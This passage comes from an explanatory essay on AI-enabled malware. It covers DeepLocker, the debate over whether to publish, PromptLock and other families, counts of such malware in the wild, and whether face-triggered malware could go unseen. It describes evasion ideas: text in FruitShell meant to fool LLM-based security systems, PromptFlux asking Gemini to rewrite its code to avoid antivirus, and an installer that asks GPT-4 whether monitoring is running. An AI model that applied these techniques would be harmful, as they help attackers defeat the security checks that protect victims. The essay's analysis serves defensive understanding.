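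Their contrasting example is a 2003 publication about master-key systems, in which one key opens every door in a building. A computer security researcher showed how to work out the master key from any ordinary key. Fixing the problem would have been expensive because owners would have had to replace their locks. Locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI research would often be more like the lock case than the software case. For example, a program that imitates a chief executive's voice exploits people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. They tentatively concluded that publishing would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases.

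DeepLocker fits neither example neatly. It did not depend on a flaw in any one product, so IBM had no vendor to warn and no fix to wait for. But antivirus companies can quickly send new detection rules to the computers it ran on, so defending against it would not require people to change their habits.

Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use an idea but not to think of it themselves. In DeepLocker's case the zone was probably small. If Gonsalves was right, the people with most reason to want such malware worked for governments, and many of them could have invented it. Ordinary criminals would have had less use for it and, without the code, more difficulty making it. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, and there may well have been a capable group that had not thought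 of using a face as a key.

They reject a common defence of publishing, that somebody else would soon have published the same thing. They say a researcher should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" By that standard, it matters what later researchers did with the idea.

### Later papers

Academics quickly took up DeepLocker. Ji and colleagues treated it as the model case of "unbreakable malware", and *AI-Powered GUI Attack and Its Defensive Methods* (2020) cited it as one of the most advanced examples of AI-powered malware. Wang, Liu and Cui cited it in *EvilModel* (2021), which presented a different way to combine malware with neural networks. Like IBM, they argued that their work could be useful for defence.

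In *MalModel*, Hua, Bai and colleagues (2024) also cited DeepLocker and developed a related method for phone applications. They went further than IBM, writing that they had made their tools public "to facilitate the future research". Shevlane and Dafoe had predicted that even a publication without code would often lead to further work that makes the idea easier to apply. IBM could not control what others built and released after its demonstration.

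Some researchers publish less freely. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes malware that an attacker can activate remotely in LiDAR sensors, which measure distance with lasers. The researchers released a dataset and some of the code but withheld the modified firmware, the software that runs the sensor, partly because releasing it "would increase misuse risk".

### PromptLock

A case from 2025 shows what can happen when a prototype becomes public before it has been explained. Researchers at New York University built ransomware that sends requests to a language model while it runs. The model looks for valuable files, writes the code to steal or encrypt them, and composes the ransom note. DeepLocker, by contrast, carried its own model.

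While testing the program, the team uploaded it to VirusTotal without clearly marking it as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. The antivirus company ESET found it there, named it PromptLock, and on 27 August announced it as "the first AI-powered ransomware" (ESET, 2025). The New York researchers then contacted ESET, which added an update about their study to its announcement on 3 September. ESET maintained that its findings "remain valid" and that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

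Md Raz, the lead author, said the alarm showed that such systems were "sophisticated enough to deceive security experts". That overstates the prototype's sophistication. ESET did not know who had made PromptLock, but its press release had already said, correctly, that it considered the program a proof of concept, though it added that the threat was "very real". OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the prototype as a potential danger that had caused no actual harm.

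Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) had no security product to sell, but they made strong claims too. In *Ransomware 3.0*, they wrote that malware like theirs leaves "traditional defenses ineffective" because its code differs on every run. Yet their prototype started out installed on the victim's computer and did not try to evade its security software. They also recommended some fairly traditional defences, such as watching who opens sensitive files and planting decoys.

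In their paper, they justify publication much as IBM had, saying it helps defenders prepare before criminals use the method. They also write that "no usable ransomware samples were released", which is hard to accept given the upload to VirusTotal. iTnews reported that the prototype did not work outside the laboratory, but the security company Splunk describes in *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* how it ran the prototype in its own laboratory.

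Splunk's researchers recorded what the program did and used the recordings to develop ways of detecting similar malware. This is the kind of benefit IBM claimed in its vaccine argument, and it happened because outsiders had a sample to examine. IBM avoided the kind of confusion that surrounded PromptLock by announcing DeepLocker itself, but if it kept DeepLocker private, other companies had only a description to work from. Shevlane and Dafoe mention a compromise in which the riskier material goes only to other researchers. IBM could have offered DeepLocker privately to antivirus companies, though its post doesn't mention any such offer, and the New York team could have labelled its upload.

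## Has malware of this kind appeared since?

Stoecklin told Reuters in August 2018 that attacks of this sort "may have happened already" (as quoted in Carrier Management's version of the story) and that people would see them in two or three years. Nobody can disprove the first claim, but the predicted sightings would have been due by about August 2021.

Whether it came true depends on what he meant, because people have since used the name "AI malware" for at least three different things:

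- AI-written malware, whose author had help from an AI model. It need not contain or use AI when it runs.
- Malware that queries a model, which sends requests to a language model while running, for example to obtain commands.
- Malware with an embedded trigger model, which carries its own neural network and uses it to decide whether it has reached its victim. DeepLocker belongs here.

AI-written malware is now common. Malware that queries a model turned up in a real attack in 2025, about four years after the deadline in Stoecklin's forecast. The latest explicit statement on malware like DeepLocker is from March 2026, when Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, the research group of a large security company, said it knew of no malware in the wild that ran an AI-directed attack locally on the victim's computer. Stoecklin was describing DeepLocker when he made the forecast, so it is probably fairest to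 call the forecast wrong.

### 2019 to 2022

*When artificial intelligence goes awry*, published by the antivirus company Malwarebytes in 2019, uses DeepLocker as a case study. The company's researchers knew of no AI-enabled malware in the wild. They expected criminals to start using AI within one to three years, "but in minimal ways". Their timetable was close to Stoecklin's, though their tone was much calmer.

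In December 2022, more than a year after Stoecklin's deadline, there was still "little evidence of AI-enabled attacks in the wild", according to Aksela, Marchal and colleagues (2022), in *The security threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks*, a study that the security company WithSecure wrote for Traficom, the Finnish communications agency. The only confirmed cases they knew of were impersonations. In 2019, for instance, fraudsters had imitated an executive's voice to get $243,000 out of a British energy company. (The study's abstract is a good deal more alarming and calls AI-enabled attacks a threat that organisations already cannot cope with.)

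Technical difficulty doesn't explain very well why nobody seemed to be copying DeepLocker. Aksela and colleagues thought that malware with AI inside it was more than five years away. Attackers would have to tune a model by trial and error on computers they did not control, and pack machine-learning libraries into the malware, which would make the file much bigger. But they were mostly thinking of malware that plans its own attack, which would need a large model. DeepLocker's network only had to recognise a face, and IBM had already fitted it into a video-conferencing application.

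### Malware that queries a model

On 5 November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described five malware families with AI capabilities that Google considered new. Google had seen three of them in real operations.

| Family | Use of AI | Class | Google's status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptSteal | Asks a language model for commands that collect documents and system information | Queries a model | Observed in operations |
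| QuietVault | Uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for secrets | Queries a model | Observed in operations |
| FruitShell | Contains text meant to get past security systems that use language models | None of the three | Observed in operations |
| PromptFlux | Asks Google's Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software will miss it | Queries a model | Experimental |
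| PromptLock | Asks a model for scripts that search, steal and encrypt files | Queries a model | Experimental |

PromptSteal is the most important case. In June 2025, Google found that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, was using it against Ukraine. The malware is disguised as an image generator. While the user makes pictures, it sends requests to Qwen, an openly available language model, runs the commands it gets back, and sends the files it collects to the attackers. Google called this its first observation of malware querying a language model in live operations.

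The model's contribution was modest. The malware prompts it for commands to copy office documents and PDFs into a folder, but a programmer could have written those commands into the malware. The model also had no part in choosing the victim.

PromptFlux sounds more like the self-taught malware that Reuters had warned about in 2018. One version asked Gemini to rewrite its entire source code every hour. But in the samples Google examined, the author had disabled the function that updated the malware's code, and Google judged that PromptFlux could not compromise a victim's device. Google still named it next to PromptSteal in its key findings, so anyone who skipped the table could easily have thought that attackers were using both.

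Google Threat Intelligence Group's next update, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), appeared in February and was less dramatic. It describes attackers using AI mainly to become more productive at research, deception and writing malware.

### Two very different counts

Palo Alto Networks Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) covers 405 malware samples. Only 12 had turned up on computers the company protected, and its products blocked all 12. Most of the rest were research prototypes, samples companies used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with an AI product's name on it. Some of the ransomware demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can withdraw money.

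The study's data from customers' computers run from December 2024 to June 2025, ending 14 months before publication. The 12 could not have included PromptLock, for example, which surfaced in August 2025. The figure therefore does not describe the situation in August 2026, when the study was published.

Unit 42 also used very broad criteria for AI involvement. A sample qualified if AI was part of how it worked, how it reached its victims or how its makers branded it, so cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename counted. FunkSec, a ransomware family that researchers believe an AI model partly wrote, accounts for most of the 12. (Unit 42 writes of seven FunkSec variants but lists eight files.) The others are a fake recipe application, a fake Dropbox installer, a program that steals information, and a file that qualified because it arrived alongside AI-branded bait. Some of these are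 at most AI-written malware, and those that used AI only in their branding belong to none of the three classes. Unit 42 does not report an embedded trigger model in any of them, and the August study does not discuss locally run models.

Arctic Wolf, another security company, reached a total 55 times as large. Between February 2025 and February 2026, it found 22,331 files in malware collections that matched its rules for spotting AI. Most of the rules were based on traces that a chatbot leaves in code, such as tutorial-style comments, emoji and citation marks from a web search.

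Arctic Wolf's total is a rough measure of how much malware people are making with AI's help, and it includes files that may never have left their author's computer except to go into a collection. Unit 42 started with a much smaller set of files and checked how many had reached one company's customers. Neither total is a count of victims. Neither search was well suited to finding a new DeepLocker, because a person could write the code without a chatbot and would have no reason to mention AI in the filename.

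About 8% of Arctic Wolf's files, or some 1,800, appeared to query a model while running, mostly for simple things like inventing names or messages. Unit 42 had analyzed a good example in March, an information stealer that prompted OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for a technique to avoid detection but only wrote the answer to a log file. The program also logged that its AI integration was "100% OPERATIONAL", and by default it sent stolen data to the same computer it was running on.

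Arctic Wolf could tie only 1.4% of its files, around 310, to known groups or targeted attacks. Signature-based antivirus products had missed 39% of the files when the company collected them, which it took as a sign that the code was new. Some of them may have escaped notice because they didn't work. Arctic Wolf found samples that crashed before doing any harm because they tried to load a well-known Windows hacking program as if it were a Python library.

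Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry outbreak in 2017 and so knew DeepLocker's payload unusually well, wrote in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* in September 2026 that AI-automated attacks were "still extremely rare" and that most attackers had not adopted generative AI. He gave no count, but he had spent over a decade studying criminals' servers and source code from the inside. Arctic Wolf, by contrast, calls AI-assisted development a routine part of attackers' work. Both could be nearly right, because most of Arctic Wolf's files came from unknown or less skilled authors, while Hutchins was thinking of people who already make a living from crime.

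### Near cases

Two companies have explicitly denied that malware with its own model exists in the wild, but neither was referring to DeepLocker. Recorded Future's *AI Malware*, which covers cases up to November 2025, reports "no confirmed examples" of malware running its own model on victims' machines. But its definition of AI malware includes only generative AI and language models, so a network that recognises faces would not count. Unit 42's statement of March 2026 was about whole attacks directed by a local AI, though it added that attackers still had "significant challenges" in embedding models in malware to make decisions, which is closer to DeepLocker's design.

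If small models count, malware has been running them on victims' phones for years. In March 2023 ESET reported altered versions of WhatsApp and Telegram that stole cryptocurrency. Some used optical character recognition, which turns a picture of writing into text, to search victims' photos for the words that unlock a cryptocurrency wallet. ESET knew of no earlier Android malware that did this.

Kaspersky's *Take my money* (2025) describes a later campaign, SparkCat, which used similar tactics on Android phones and iPhones. According to Kaspersky, the infected apps on Google's official store had more than 242,000 downloads, a figure Bruce Schneier repeated in *Screenshot-Reading Malware* (2025). Schneier, a cryptographer who co-wrote the 1998 paper on environmental keying, said he had not heard of the tactic before, although ESET had reported it nearly two years earlier.

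SparkCat used its model to choose which data to take, whereas DeepLocker used one to choose which person to attack. SparkCat's operators wanted as many victims as possible, and the app searched the photos of anyone who installed it. Its model also did not lock a payload, and Kaspersky's analysts could tell what it searched for.

Another phone case became public in January 2026, when *Machine learning–powered Android Trojans bypass script-based Ad Click detection* (Paganini, 2026) reported a discovery by the Russian antivirus company Doctor Web. According to Doctor Web's *Android.Phantom trojans are bundled with modded games and popular apps*, the malware came inside mobile games, one of which had more than 61,000 downloads. It opens websites in a hidden browser, takes screenshots, and uses a machine-learning model to find advertisements and tap on them, which earns its makers money. The malware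 downloads this model from a server, whereas DeepLocker carried its own. The model does not identify the phone's owner.

The program most similar to DeepLocker is probably one that Unit 42 described in March 2026. It is designed to install Sliver, an open-source tool for simulated attacks. It first collects details of the computer, such as its name, the programs running on it and how long it has been on, and sends them to OpenAI's GPT-4 with a prompt asking whether it is safe to proceed. It launches Sliver only if the answer is yes. In one logged exchange, GPT-4's answer was no because a monitoring program was running.

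Here, at last, a model decides whether a payload runs. Unit 42 even raised the same worry as IBM, that defenders might be unable to work out which program or setting the malware was avoiding. The resemblance is limited, though:

1. The model is on OpenAI's servers, so this is malware that queries a model, and defenders can look for the connection.
2. The program asks whether anybody is watching. It does not ask whether it has found a particular victim.
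3. It decrypts the payload before it asks. An analyst can therefore take the payload from memory, or change the answer from no to yes. With DeepLocker there would be no answer to change, because the face supplied the key.

Unit 42 found the program through public sources and did not report any victims. It suggested that a logical next step would be a small model that ran locally to evaluate the computer. IBM had demonstrated something very similar more than seven years earlier.

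### Too good to be caught?

In 2018, Reuters suggested that nobody had caught malware that clearly relied on machine learning because the programs might be too good to be caught. The phone malware and PromptSteal have since shown that malware using AI can be caught. Malware with an embedded trigger model could still be in circulation without anyone having noticed.

Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that attackers have or have not used such malware. Let *d* be the probability that, if they had, somebody would have found and reported it by now. After years without a report, the probability that attackers have used it falls from one half to (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*). That is one in three if *d* is 0.5 and one in 11 if *d* is 0.9. The probability stays at one half only if *d* is zero, which is what "too good to be caught" assumes.

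There are good reasons to think *d* is well above zero, and the best is Gauss. Kaspersky found and announced it even though its analysts could not decrypt the payload, so malware can be detected even when its trigger condition is unreadable.

Aksela and colleagues explained better than Reuters had why evidence of AI attacks is scarce. Investigators rarely see the attackers' own servers, where most of the AI probably runs. A model that criminals use to pick targets or write emails leaves little trace on the victim's side. This explanation applies least to DeepLocker, because its neural network has to travel to the victim's computer, where investigators do look.

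Security companies also have strong reasons to announce such a find. Hutchins complains that they rush to publish "anything remotely AI-shaped", and even PromptLock was in the news for weeks. A company that found a real DeepLocker would be very unlikely to keep quiet about it unless a customer or a government insisted.

On the other hand, Gauss was easier to notice than DeepLocker might be. Its other parts were spying on thousands of computers, which gave Kaspersky something to find. A video-conferencing application that worked properly and never reached its target might give nobody a reason to examine it. If it did reach its target, investigators might have only one infected computer to study.

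The number of attacks therefore matters a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that each campaign has a 5% chance of being discovered, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stay hidden is then 0.95 to the power of the number of campaigns, which is about 0.6% for 100 campaigns and 77% for five. The lack of reports is thus strong evidence against widespread use, but very weak evidence against a handful of operations aimed at a few people.

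### Cheaper ways to choose a victim

The simplest explanation for the lack of reported cases is that attackers rarely need facial recognition. It is useful mainly to an attacker who knows who the victim is but knows nothing about the victim's computer. An attacker who has the victim's email address can send the malware only to that person. One who knows the name of a company's network can use it for environmental keying. This also hides the payload from analysts, but it works when the camera is covered and carries no risk of confusing a stranger's face with the target's.

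A list of programs to check for is enough for malware that only has to avoid being watched. Unit 42 notes that malware has traditionally used such lists for the step where the Sliver installer queried GPT-4, and calls the older method efficient.

Gonsalves had pointed out in 2018 that criminals mostly don't need precision. Malwarebytes predicted in 2019 that they would not develop sophisticated attacks as long as spam with a malicious attachment still worked. Aksela and colleagues listed the same lack of motive among the things holding AI attacks back, and expected it to change if security products made the old methods unprofitable. According to Hutchins, this had not happened by September 2026. He thought ransomware gangs had not bothered to automate even steps that a simple script could handle, because they were "winning consistently already" and could buy most of what they needed as a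 service for less than it would cost to build with AI.

Intelligence services are the most likely exception. Aksela and colleagues point out that these services can afford to hire AI specialists, and that malware able to make its own decisions would need less contact with its makers and be harder to trace to them. Intelligence operations are also few and narrowly targeted, so the lack of public cases is weaker evidence about them than about other attackers. But intelligence services also have older techniques, such as the environmental keying in Gauss.
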